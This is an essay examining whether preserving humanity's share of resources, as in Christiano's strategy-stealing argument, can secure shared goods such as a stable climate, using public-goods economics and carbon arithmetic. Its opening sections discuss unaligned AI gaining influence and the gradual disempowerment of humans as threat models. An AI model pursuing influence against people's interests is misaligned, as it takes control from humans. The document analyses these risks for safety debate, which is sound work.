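# Shared goods that a proportional share of resources cannot secure

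## The share argument and the goods it leaves out

Land can be divided, so a group that owns a tenth of the world's land can fence and farm its part more or less whatever the neighbours do. But the group cannot have a tenth of a stable climate while the rest of the world overheats, because a stable climate is a good that comes at one level for everybody. Economists have studied such goods at least since the 1950s, mostly to find out what governments should pay for. These goods also matter to a debate about advanced AI. According to one hopeful argument, if people keep their resource share (their fraction of the world's wealth, computing power, land and similar assets) and AI systems work faithfully for them, they keep their share of the future too. That may well be right about land and money, but it is much less obviously right about a stable climate, a biosphere free of engineered plagues,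 or a supply of news that people can trust.

### The argument from symmetry

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the argument in 2019. He imagined a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not share, controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% of resources each, so that every group is the same size as the unaligned AI.
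2. Each group has AI systems that are as capable as the unaligned AI and that try to do what the group wants.
3. Whatever plan the unaligned AI finds for gaining influence, each group can therefore find a plan that works about as well.
4. All hundred parties are now in the same position. By symmetry each can expect the same influence over the long-run future, which leaves humans with 99% of it.

Step 2 requires intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. Such a system can serve a foolish owner as faithfully as a wise one. The step also requires that aligned systems need few more resources than unaligned ones, since a group that spends far more of its resources on alignment will fall behind.

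Step 3 is what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption: whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the distant future, a human group of about the same size can use a counterpart strategy to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money in a bank or spare computing capacity. Christiano cares about flexibility because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an unaligned AI may have had a definite goal from the start. The assumption looks easy to meet for ordinary accumulation, because an aligned AI can run the same kind of business as an unaligned one, with the profits going to humans.

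The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory argument in which neither player copies the other's moves. In a symmetric two-player game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If a winning strategy for the second player existed, the first player could make any move, then follow that same strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible. In Christiano's version, the humans' AI systems likewise find their own plans by running a search as good as the unaligned AI's. The humans don't have to watch the unaligned AI and copy it one move later, which would be useless if its first move were decisive.

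Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail, but he considers it close enough to the truth to act on. It is also narrower than people sometimes think, because it concerns only influence. The share-preservation claim, that humanity stays safe if human groups keep their resource shares, is stronger. Someone could accept the assumption in full and still reject the claim, because 99% of the influence might not be enough to secure a tolerable world.

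### Taylor's theorem and its fixed total

The symmetry in step 4 has a mathematical basis, which Jessica Taylor worked out in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Her games have *n* players. Each player picks an action from the same list, some unknown fact *x* about the world also plays a part, and player *i* then receives a share *s<sub>i</sub>*. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one:

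*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>* = 1

The games are symmetric, meaning that if two players swap places, their shares swap and nothing else changes. A coalition is a set of players who can coordinate their actions, including by drawing lots.

Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1. Taylor proved that, given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that earns it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the value of *x*. In the proof, the coalition splits into *k* − 1 teams, each as big as the group of outsiders, and any players left over can act in any way. Each team chooses its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the outsiders. Counting the outsiders, there are now *k* interchangeable teams with the same expected share, which is at most 1/*k* because all the shares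 add up to one. The outsiders therefore get at most 1/*k* in expectation, and the coalition gets the rest. Setting *k* = 100 gives Christiano's 99%.

The theorem protects large majorities but gives no such guarantee to a group with a tenth of the resources. A second result from Taylor explains why, using a game in which every player names a number from 1 to 1,000 and those who named the most popular number split everything. A majority can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. The outsiders have one chance in a thousand of naming the same number, so together they can expect no more than a thousandth of the total, even if they are 49% of the players. In games of this kind, a tenth of the players keep a tenth of the winnings only if the others don't combine against them.

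Even a majority can end up with less than its proportional share. In one five-player game, everyone starts with a stake of 1 and chooses red or blue, and each player in the more popular colour pays 1 into a pot that the players in the less popular colour divide. Two allies who choose different colours always profit at the expense of the other three. The three do best by splitting two and one, which leaves them with 2.5 of the 5 units. They are 60% of the players but hold 50% of the money, exactly the floor that Taylor's theorem sets for *k* = 2.

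Taylor also pointed to a practical difficulty. In her model an action means the same thing for everyone, but in the real world the right way to gain resources depends on a party's circumstances, and it is not obvious how to adapt another party's strategy to one's own.

For goods like the climate, though, the problem is in the equation, where the shares add up to one no matter what anybody does. This makes the contest constant-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss and no combination of actions can reduce the total to be won. Christiano has a reason for believing something close to this about the very long run. He thinks that which outcomes are achievable depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet affect, so present decisions mainly shift whose preferences carry weight, with extinction as the big exception. On that scale, the ruin of one planet's climate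 hardly matters, though it would matter to the people living there.

Suppose instead that the total is *T* and that *T* depends on how everyone behaves. Symmetry still gives each of the hundred parties *T*/100. Suppose also that the unaligned AI discovers a very profitable strategy that halves *T* if all hundred use it. The 99 human groups can keep their 99% share by copying the strategy perfectly, but that doesn't stop the total from shrinking, so they end up with 49.5% of the original *T*.

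### Excludable and rival goods

The economist Paul Samuelson wrote down the relevant distinction in 1954 as a pair of equations. For a private good such as bread, the amounts that individuals consume add up to the total:

*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>* = *X*

For what he called a collective consumption good, everyone's amount is the total:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> = … = *x<sub>n</sub>* = *X*

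Taylor's games have the form of the bread equation, where "a tenth" has a definite meaning. In the other equation, no one can receive a tenth of the good, because anyone who gets any of it gets all of it, whatever its level.

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists who spent much of their careers on commonly held resources, later arranged goods in a fourfold table. One dimension is whether a good is excludable. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep others out of it at reasonable cost. The other dimension is whether it is rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others. (Elinor Ostrom came to prefer the word "subtractable", which is uglier and clearer.)

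| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a plot of farmland | Club good: a subscription news service |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open ocean | Public good: a stable climate |

The bottom row contains the shared goods, which are non-excludable goods whose level is the same for everyone. They include both pure public goods and commons that people can deplete. Goods can also change rows. Anyone with an aerial could watch any television broadcast in range until broadcasters learned to scramble the signal and sell decoders. Excludability depends on technology and law as much as on the good itself, so a good that is non-excludable today may later become excludable.

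The atmosphere belongs in two cells at once. As a dump for emissions it is rival, because only so much carbon dioxide can go into the air before warming passes any given level, and each tonne that one country emits leaves a tonne less room for the rest. A stable climate is non-rival, because a farmer who relies on a predictable monsoon takes nothing away from the farmer in the next valley. Filling the dump destabilises the climate, but only the dump can be divided into permits, which governments can hand out or sell. A group that owned a tenth of the permits and left them all unused would have secured a tenth of the dump, but it would still live in whatever climate the owners of the other nine tenths produced.

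### Three meanings of "cannot secure"

The claim that a share of resources cannot secure a shared good has at least three meanings, and the argument looks quite different under each.

It can mean that a group cannot hold a portion of the good alone. This is true of every shared good by definition, and it is the least worrying of the three meanings, because nobody needs a private tenth of a stable climate if the climate is stable for everyone.

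A stronger meaning is that the group cannot bring the common level of the good up to what it wants, even by spending everything it has. Whether this is true depends on how much the good costs and on the combination rule, which turns separate parties' efforts into the common level. Deflecting an asteroid protects everybody, and a single group with a tenth of the world's resources could probably pay for the whole job. It would then have secured the good, even though it could not hold a private portion of the safety it had bought. But a group that controls a tenth of the world's emissions cannot bring the total to zero, because it can stop only its own.

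The statement can also mean that the group cannot stop others from lowering the level, even if it has ample means to raise the good to the level it wants. For example, it could pay for excellent vaccines and hospitals everywhere and remain exposed to anyone who can release a new pathogen. Its security then depends on how few resources one party needs to do damage, how many another needs to undo it, and whether anybody can detect and restrain the party that does it. A very large share may help with this, since those who hold most of the world's resources can often forbid things, but a tenth may help rather little.

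If a group can set and defend the level of a good, the share-preservation claim still holds for that good, even though nobody can own a part of it. The claim is doubtful where a group can do neither. I expect most real cases to fall in between.

### Gradual disempowerment and the reply to it

The share argument has become prominent partly as an answer to the worry, set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states now serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Workers receive around 60% of US national income, a share that has stayed roughly stable for over a century, and they spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens content.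 If AI takes over the work, these systems no longer depend on people, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Each failure then worsens the others, as when companies that have replaced their workers use their growing wealth to shape the laws on replacing workers.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The paper's most contested claim is that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent disempowerment.

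Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that claim in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if alignment works and costs little, people can have AI representatives that manage their assets and warn them when an arrangement threatens their position. Shareholders who want to keep their power will then vote to protect it, out of self-interest and without needing to coordinate. He knew of objections to strategy-stealing, but none seemed to him "existential" once everyone had a superintelligent, aligned representative and humans were physically robust against bioweapons. His reply applies the share argument to bureaucracies and market pressures instead of to an unaligned AI.

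I think this is a good reply about ownership, since it is hard to see why owners with excellent advisers would lose their assets. One of the paper's authors answered that races to the bottom might still be hard to avoid, and that much depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is very hard, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Another participant gave an example. Suppose half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end a race towards weaker oversight of AI, but the race continues because the other half think the treaty is stupid and stay out. People who ignore good advice about divisible assets mostly lose their own money, but people who ignore it about a shared good lose that good for everyone.

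Greenblatt conceded something close to this in the same exchange. He expected some harmful competitive races and side effects, and said that perhaps "the biosphere will physically be mostly destroyed (though humans will survive)". He did not consider this a loss of human control, because people would still control their resources through their AI representatives.

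## How separate efforts combine into one shared level

The outcome Greenblatt describes, in which the biosphere is ruined but people still control their resources, can come about without mistakes or betrayal. It can happen even when owners have excellent advice and each does what is best for itself given what the others do. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) presents the standard economic model of how this happens.

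### Ten groups and one shared good

In the model, each group *i* has wealth *w<sub>i</sub>* and splits it between private use *x<sub>i</sub>* and a contribution *g<sub>i</sub>* to the shared good:

*x<sub>i</sub>* + *g<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>*

The level of the good is the sum of the contributions:

*G* = *g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>*

Each group cares only about its own private use and the common level, and it wants more of both as it gets richer. All groups choose their contributions at the same time, and none can make a binding promise. The relevant outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no group could do better by changing only its own contribution. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved, under very weak assumptions, that exactly one such equilibrium exists.

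Suppose ten groups each hold 10 units of wealth, and each values its situation at ln *x* + ln *G*, where *x* is its private use and *G* is the level of the shared good. An extra unit of private use is worth 1/*x* to a group and an extra unit of the shared good is worth 1/*G*, so each matters less the more of it there already is. Since ln *x* + ln *G* = ln(*xG*), a group prefers whichever outcome gives it the higher product *xG*.

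A group keeps contributing while 1/*G* exceeds 1/*x* and stops when *x* = *G*. If all ten groups stop there, the total wealth of 100 has to cover ten private portions and one shared level, all of the same size. So 11*G* = 100 and *G* = 9.09. Each group contributes 0.91, keeps 9.09 and has a product of 82.6.

The groups could do far better with a common plan. One more unit of the good benefits all ten of them, so together they value it at 10/*G*, while the group that contributes it gives up only 1/*x*. They should therefore keep contributing until *G* = 10*x*, which happens at *x* = 5 and *G* = 50. Each group's product is then 250, about three times as high as before. But each group would gain by contributing less than the plan requires. By keeping one more unit for itself, it gains about 0.2 and loses only about 0.02 from the reduction in the shared good.

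If its nine neighbours contributed nothing, a group would spend half its wealth and reach *x* = *G* = 5. The neighbours would enjoy the same 5 while keeping all their wealth, so their product would be 50, compared with the contributor's 25. A group that holds a tenth of the wealth and acts alone therefore provides only a tenth of the level that the common plan would.

In practice the neighbours would adjust, making a devoted group less effective than it might hope. Suppose one group commits in advance to contributing *g*, and the other nine then choose what suits them. The level is then *G* = 9 + *g*/10. Each unit from the committed group raises the level by only a tenth of a unit, because the others cut their contributions by a combined nine tenths. If the group gave away everything it had, it would raise the level from 9.09 to 10.

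Commitment pays off much better for a selfish group. By announcing that it will contribute nothing, it lowers the level to 9, keeps its 10 units and gets a product of 90. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, found the same tendency in a related two-party model. Total effort is never higher when the parties move one after the other than when they move at the same time, and it can be lower.

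Better advice would not help, since the groups in the model already make no mistakes. If ten intent-aligned AI systems each served one group, each would recommend that its group contribute 0.91. Even if every group has a faithful and capable AI, as Christiano's condition requires, the groups still end up with less than a fifth of the level they would all prefer.

### How the division of wealth affects the level

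If half a unit of wealth moves from one group to another, the poorer group holds 9.5 and contributes 0.41, and the richer one holds 10.5 and contributes 1.41. Together they still contribute 1.82, so *G* stays at 9.09.

Economists call this the neutrality theorem. Peter Warr proved it first, in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian then generalised it (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*). The proof is short, and Cornes and Hartley (2006) gave a particularly simple version in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*. For any given level of the good, a contributing group wants one particular amount of private use. If its wealth changes while the level does not, the whole change therefore goes into its contribution. When one contributor gains what another loses, the two changes cancel and the old level is still an equilibrium. Because the equilibrium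 is unique, the groups must return to that level.

Cornes and Hartley also concluded that contributors with the same tastes end up with the same private use, and are therefore equally well off, even if they started with different wealth. In the example, the groups that start with 9.5 and 10.5 both keep 9.09 for themselves. Within this range, a larger share of resources improves neither the shared good nor the owner's life, because the owner spends the difference on a good that everybody enjoys.

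However, neutrality holds only if the transfer is between contributors and the loser gives up less than its original contribution, here 0.91 units. Suppose instead that nine of the groups each give 2 units to the tenth, leaving them with 8 each and the tenth with 28. The tenth group spends half its wealth on the good, and *G* rises to 14. With these tastes, a group contributes only if its wealth exceeds the level of the good, so the other nine contribute nothing.

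Yet everyone is better off. The small groups' product has risen from 82.6 to 112, and the large group's has risen to 196. Each small group has gained by letting its share of the world's resources fall from 10% to 8%. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, whose work Faias and colleagues summarise, proved more generally that transfers from non-contributors to a contributor can benefit both sides. The groups have to act together, though. If only one group handed over 2 units, *G* would rise only to 9.2 and that group's product would fall to 73.6.

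This unequal world also illustrates a claim by Mancur Olson, the economist whose 1965 book on collective action made the subject famous. He argued that small parties tend to rely on large ones because they know a large party has enough at stake to provide the good for itself. In the example, a group with 28% of the wealth pays the whole cost. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to military alliances in 1966, and according to Varian, later studies of alliances have repeatedly returned to NATO. Even though it pays for everything, the large group in the example still has almost twice the product of the small ones. The small groups can raise the level by contributing, but for every unit they add, the large group does best to cut its own contribution by half a unit.

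How many owners there are matters more than exactly what each of them holds. If *k* equal owners divide the same 100 units, each again stops at *x* = *G*, which gives:

*G* = 100/(*k* + 1)

| Equal owners | Level when they act separately | Best common level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 50 |

The best level is 50 in every row, so the shortfall comes entirely from dividing the decision. This is a difficulty for Christiano's argument from 99 separate human groups. The split is a device for reasoning about influence, and the groups are free to cooperate. But if people actually managed their affairs in a hundred separate portfolios, the table suggests they would supply almost none of a good that depends on the sum of their efforts.

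A single owner of everything would supply 50 units of the good and keep the other 50, but few people would consider that a solution. Adding new owners who bring their own wealth does not work either. With a thousand groups of 10 units each, separate contributions produce a level of 9.99, while the best common plan would produce 5,000.

### Damage from outside

Now suppose something destroys 20 units of the shared good. Each of the ten groups still has its 10 units of wealth, exactly a tenth of the total. Each triples its contribution, from 0.91 to 2.73. Together they contribute 27.3 units, but 20 of those only make up for the damage, so both *x* and *G* settle at 7.27. The product falls from 82.6 to 52.9.

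Of the 20 units destroyed, 18.2 come out of the groups' private use and only 1.8 out of the level of the good, because the groups divert wealth to repairing it. Measuring only the level of the good would therefore miss nine tenths of the loss, and measuring only how wealth is divided would miss all of it, since the division does not change. No group could make the repair alone, because its entire wealth is half of what is missing.

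With a common plan, the groups would respond to the same damage by choosing *x* = 4 and *G* = 40, for a product of 160. That is nearly twice what they get acting separately in an undamaged world. In this example, failing to cooperate lowers the product more than the damage does.

The 20 units here are a fixed loss, like storm damage, but damage from an opponent depends on what the opponent hopes to gain. Varian sketched a contest in which a system's chance of survival depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. He compared each side's cost per unit of effort with the value it places on winning. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender spends all it can and the attacker makes just enough effort to keep it doing so. Wealth limits effort, but low effort costs and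 a large stake give a side the upper hand, so a defender with most of the resources can still be at a disadvantage if attacking is cheap enough.

### Four ways to combine efforts

All the numbers so far assume that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that many shared goods work differently, and compared the sum with two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under a best-shot rule, the largest does. A fourth rule is the threshold rule, under which a good exists only if the contributions cover its cost.

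| Rule | Level of the good | Example | Ten groups acting separately | One group if nobody else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *G* = *g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>* | A city wall whose strength depends on the builders' total work | 9.09 | 5 |
| Weakest link | *G* = min(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g<sub>n</sub>*) | A dike around an island | Anything from 0 to 5 | 0 |
| Best shot | *G* = max(*g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g<sub>n</sub>*) | A research breakthrough | 5, with one group paying | 5 |
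| Threshold at cost *C* | *G* = 1 if *g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>* ≥ *C*, otherwise 0 | A streetlight | 1, if it is worth more than *C* to them together and contributions are refundable | 1, only if it is worth *C* to that group |

**Weakest link.** Hirshleifer's example is a dike that protects a round island. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a family gains nothing by building higher than its neighbours. Each group therefore wants to match the lowest of the others, up to the height it would choose if everyone matched it, which is 5 with the tastes above. Any common height between 0 and 5 is an equilibrium.

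A group with a tenth of the resources can do little to raise the level here, but by contributing nothing it can hold everyone at zero, however rich the others are. The others can avoid this if they are able to build on that group's land. With nine stretches of the dike at 5 and the tenth missing, the nine groups could then close the gap by contributing 0.56 units each.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about such goods. The best equilibrium, at 5, is also the level ten identical groups would choose if they planned together, and no group gains by going below it. He argued that disasters create roughly these conditions, since a community's survival may depend on each member doing their duty, and that this explains why people behave so unselfishly during disasters.

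Cornes and Hartley gave a reason for doubt in the published version of *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (2007). They studied rules that are close to the weakest link but let one party make up very slightly for another's shortfall. Each of these rules has a single equilibrium. With the tastes and wealth of the ten groups, the equilibrium level approaches 10/11, or about 0.91, instead of 5 as the rule approaches the pure weakest link. When all contributions are equal under one of these rules, an extra unit from one group raises the level by only about a tenth of a unit, so each group stops contributing early. The more groups there are, the lower the level.

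Adding parties also makes a weakest-link system less reliable if the parties differ. Varian showed that the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the system's reliability, and a larger group is more likely to include a party whose effort is very costly.

With a **best-shot** good, only the largest contribution counts, so a second research programme that gets half as far adds nothing. In equilibrium, exactly one group contributes, spending 5, and everyone benefits. There are ten possible equilibria, one for each group that could be the contributor. Each group would prefer that another contribute, and in a real emergency they might all wait.

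This rule does most to limit the thesis that a share cannot secure a shared good. As with the asteroid, if a breakthrough costs 5 and protects everybody completely, a group with a tenth of the world's resources can pay for it and is willing to do so alone.

If the good keeps improving as spending rises, the groups could pool 50 units in a single project, but one group supplies only 5, a tenth of that. This shortfall is worse than under the sum rule, where separate efforts reached 9.09. Hirshleifer found that the best-shot rule generally tends to worsen the undersupply of the good, while the weakest-link rule tends to moderate it.

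Concentrated wealth helps here too. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two parties hold 8 units each and rank outcomes by *xG*. Whichever party pays for the good spends 4 and gets a product of 16, while the other gets 32. A party that expects to be the one who pays can do better by first giving half its wealth to the other. Holdings are then 4 and 12, and only the richer party has reason to contribute. It spends 6, which gives the poorer party a product of 24 and the richer party 36. Both are better off than they would have been with equal holdings, when the giver would have had 16 and the recipient 32.

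**Threshold.** Suppose the ten groups could build something that costs 20 units and is worth 4 to each of them. No group could afford it alone or would want to. If each contributes 2, no group has a reason to withdraw, because it would save 2 but lose 4. Every contribution is needed, so no group is tempted to free-ride by enjoying the good and leaving its cost to others.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved that voluntary contributions with a refund rule work in general for a single project such as a streetlight. People contribute what they like, and a collector builds the light if the money covers the cost or refunds everyone if it doesn't. The proof sets aside fragile equilibria, such as one in which nobody contributes because nobody else does. In every remaining equilibrium, the collector builds the light exactly when it is worth its cost to the group as a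 whole, and no smaller group could do better on its own.

Two conditions limit this result. First, everyone has to know what the project is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman admit is a very strong assumption. People who are unsure may contribute less and hope the total is still enough. Second, the good has to come in distinct steps. With several steps, such as several streetlights, a single round of contributions no longer guarantees a good outcome, and Bagnoli and Lipman had to add further rounds. If supply is continuous, a slightly smaller contribution means only slightly less of the good, and the free-riding of the ten groups returns.

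When a good has a threshold, what a group with a tenth of the resources can achieve depends on how much the others contribute. Its contribution secures the whole good if the others have covered nine tenths of what is needed, but achieves nothing if they have covered only a third.

### Goods between the pure rules

Few real goods follow one of these rules exactly. In a 1985 correction to his paper, Hirshleifer gave a formula for cases between the sum and the weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The formula gives the plain sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. Between these extremes, weights that fall as contributions get larger describe goods for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

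Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argued that most international problems are of these mixed kinds. Pest control is an example on the weakest-link side, because a country that does more than its neighbour still gains something, but each further increase gains it less. On the best-shot side, they mention polio vaccines, where the second-best effort was not wasted because Jonas Salk's and Albert Sabin's vaccines were both useful.

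Under a pure weakest-link rule, a country that provides nothing gets nothing, but the softer rules can bring free-riding back. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each provide up to 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit, and the smaller contribution counts for more. If both provide 2 units, each has a net gain of 4, but returns diminish so sharply that either could gain by cutting back to 1. In equilibrium, one country provides 1 unit and has a net gain of 1, while the other provides nothing and gains 3.

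### What the results depend on

So far, the ten groups have had identical tastes. Suppose instead that one group gives the shared good three times the weight, so that it values ln *x* + 3 ln *G*. It then contributes 6.77 of its 10 units, which is 70% of everything the ten groups provide, and keeps far less for private use than any other group. The level rises by only about 6%, from 9.09 to 9.68, because the other groups cut back.

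Varian's own model instead assumes that a party's wealth does not affect how much it wants the good. Under the sum rule, the party with the highest benefit relative to its cost then does all the work and the rest do none. This may be the wrong party, since the one with the most to gain is not always the one that can do the work at the lowest cost. The neutrality theorem requires groups to care only about the total, not whose contribution produced it, but it does not require identical tastes.

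That assumption is the weakest part of the model as a description of people. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that, in the model, the proportion of people who contribute falls towards zero as the number of potential contributors grows. Charities in large countries have a great many donors, so Andreoni concluded that people must have other motives for giving besides concern for the total. Bernheim reached a similar conclusion about the assumption in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Some people want to have done their part, and experiments with real contributors can measure how much this motive affects what they give. It carries over to a fund or company that an AI system manages for its owner only if the owner asks for it.

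The share argument depends most on the assumption that there are no binding agreements. In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2019) regard separate action as the right benchmark where parties decide unilaterally and have little scope for commitment or repeated dealings. They argue that where there is a lot to gain, institutions arise to make cooperation possible.

Comparing the effect of one more unit at different levels shows how much the groups can gain from a bargain. At *x* = 8 and *G* = 20, a contributor gives up 0.125 in private value and gets back 0.05 from the good, for a net loss of 0.075. The other nine groups together gain 0.45, six times as much, so all ten could benefit from agreeing to contribute more. At *x* = 5 and *G* = 50, the contributor's net loss and the others' gain are both 0.18, so a bargain to contribute more would bring no further gain. Elliott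 and Golub extended this test to parties that affect one another unequally, such as towns upwind and downstream. They also showed how to find the parties without whom no bargain can help everyone. A town of any size can be essential because of its place in the network of wind and water.

If someone could enforce an agreement, what they should enforce would depend on the combination rule. Varian found that under the sum rule, it is enough to charge the party that can make the effort most easily for the losses others suffer when the system fails, because that party then weighs everyone's losses as its own. This does not work in general under the weakest-link rule, because everyone has to make an effort. A court must instead set a standard of care and make those who fall below it compensate the rest. The standard also gives the parties one level to aim for among the many possible.

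An agreement can also change very little. Arce and Sandler describe the Helsinki Protocol, a treaty in which European countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. When they adopted it in July 1985, most of the signatories had already made the cut or were well on the way. On average, they had achieved two thirds of it before the treaty was drafted, which suggests that they had mostly promised to do what they were going to do anyway.

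## A stable climate

A group contributes to a stable climate by not emitting carbon dioxide. The total effect is very nearly the sum of these contributions, so a group with a tenth of the emissions can do about a tenth of the job by stopping them. It may be able to do more by paying to remove other people's carbon dioxide from the air. One cheap technology, solar geoengineering, would also let a small group change the temperature for everybody.

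### Why warming follows the worldwide total

A tonne of carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so it warms the world by the same amount wherever it was emitted. Land and oceans absorbed about 49% of human emissions over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. Emissions from different countries and decades therefore accumulate, and global temperature depends on the total.

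The relationship between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and warming is close to a straight line, because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the last, since the gas already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans take up a smaller fraction of both the gas and the heat. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, the 2021 digest of climate science from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), put the slope at 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, still use 0.45 °C, and estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and will reach 1.5 °C around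 2030.

World emissions are a little over 40 Gt a year. CSIRO projects 43.3 Gt for 2026, of which 38.2 Gt comes from fossil fuels and the rest from changes in land use such as deforestation. With 40 Gt as a round number, 25 years of emissions give:

40 Gt × 25 = 1,000 Gt, which causes about 0.45 °C of further warming

Now suppose that a group responsible for a tenth of this stops emitting at once:

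4 Gt × 25 = 100 Gt, which averts about 0.045 °C

The group pays the whole cost of stopping, and everyone on Earth gets the same 0.045 °C, including the people who changed nothing. If climate damage fell evenly, nine tenths of the benefit would go to other people. (In fact it falls hardest on hot and poor places, so some groups would get much less than a tenth of the benefit and others much more.)

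The United States produces 13% of the world's fossil emissions and India 8%, so the imaginary group lies between them. China produces 32%. If China's share of total emissions were also 32%, it would avert about 0.14 °C of warming by stopping overnight.

The group's sacrifice would also delay warming only slightly. According to CSIRO, the world can emit another 1,035 Gt before it commits itself to 2 °C of warming, which would take 24 years at the 2026 rate. If emissions fell by a tenth immediately, it would take 26 and a half years. Even this assumes that nobody else reacts, but when a large group stops buying oil and coal, prices fall and other people burn more, much as the other groups in the ten-group model cut their contributions when one group gave generously.

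Halting warming is harder than slowing it. Allan and colleagues concluded that temperatures will stabilise, at whatever level, only when worldwide emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. If nine groups stopped and a tenth kept emitting 4 Gt a year, the world would keep warming by about 0.018 °C a decade. The nine could live with such slow warming for a long time, or cancel it by removing 4 Gt a year themselves. So one holdout can't ruin the climate as it could a weakest-link good.

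### Paying for carbon removal

A group with a tenth of the world's wealth can remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as well as cut its own emissions. It could plant forests, or pay for newer methods such as biochar (charred plant matter that holds its carbon in the soil) and direct air capture (machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air). Removing a tonne has nearly the same effect as not emitting one, so in principle a rich enough group could cancel everyone else's emissions without needing their agreement.

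Prices vary a lot by method. The Gr0ve's *Carbon Removal in 2026* (2026), a guide to the market, gives $131 to $164 a tonne for biochar and $400 to $600 or more for direct air capture. Buyers have contracted for 114 million tonnes of removal for more than $15 billion, according to cCarbon's *Global Investment in Carbon Dioxide Removal Reaches USD 11.5 Billion*, a market research firm's summary of its own report. That comes to about $130 a tonne. These prices are for small quantities, and nobody knows what the billionth tonne would cost.

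World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose the group receives a tenth of it, $12 trillion, and keeps spending for 25 years.

| What the group does | CO₂ avoided or removed | Warming averted | Removal bill at $130 a tonne | Removal bill at $500 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops its own 4 Gt a year | 100 Gt | 0.045 °C | None | None |
| Also removes 4 Gt a year | 200 Gt | 0.09 °C | $0.5 trillion a year | $2 trillion a year |
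| Instead removes all 36 Gt a year that others emit | 1,000 Gt | 0.45 °C | $4.7 trillion a year | $18 trillion a year |

On paper, at the lower price, the group could double its effect for about 4% of its income, or stop global warming alone for about 39%. At the higher price, stopping it alone would cost one and a half times the group's income.

There is almost no carbon dioxide removal (CDR) to buy. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now remove about 2,200 Mt a year, mostly by planting and regrowing forests. Newer methods remove only about 1 Mt a year, or 0.05% of the total, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (State of CDR, 2026). Direct air capture has attracted more than $4.35 billion in committed capital, but by cCarbon's count the industry has issued verified credits for just 2,088 tonnes, compared with emissions of 43 Gt.

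The newer methods are expanding by about 40% a year, and existing plants together with those under construction should be able to remove 8 Mt a year in 2030, according to News.at's *Ohne CO2-Entnahme kein Netto-Null, aber Politik noch wenig konsequent*, an Austrian report on the same assessment. cCarbon projects 35 to 63 Mt, but even 63 Mt is about 0.15% of present emissions. If capacity grew from 8 Mt by 40% a year after 2030, it would reach 36 Gt around 2055. Developers have recently built only 20% of the capacity they had planned, so they would have to do much better to sustain that growth.

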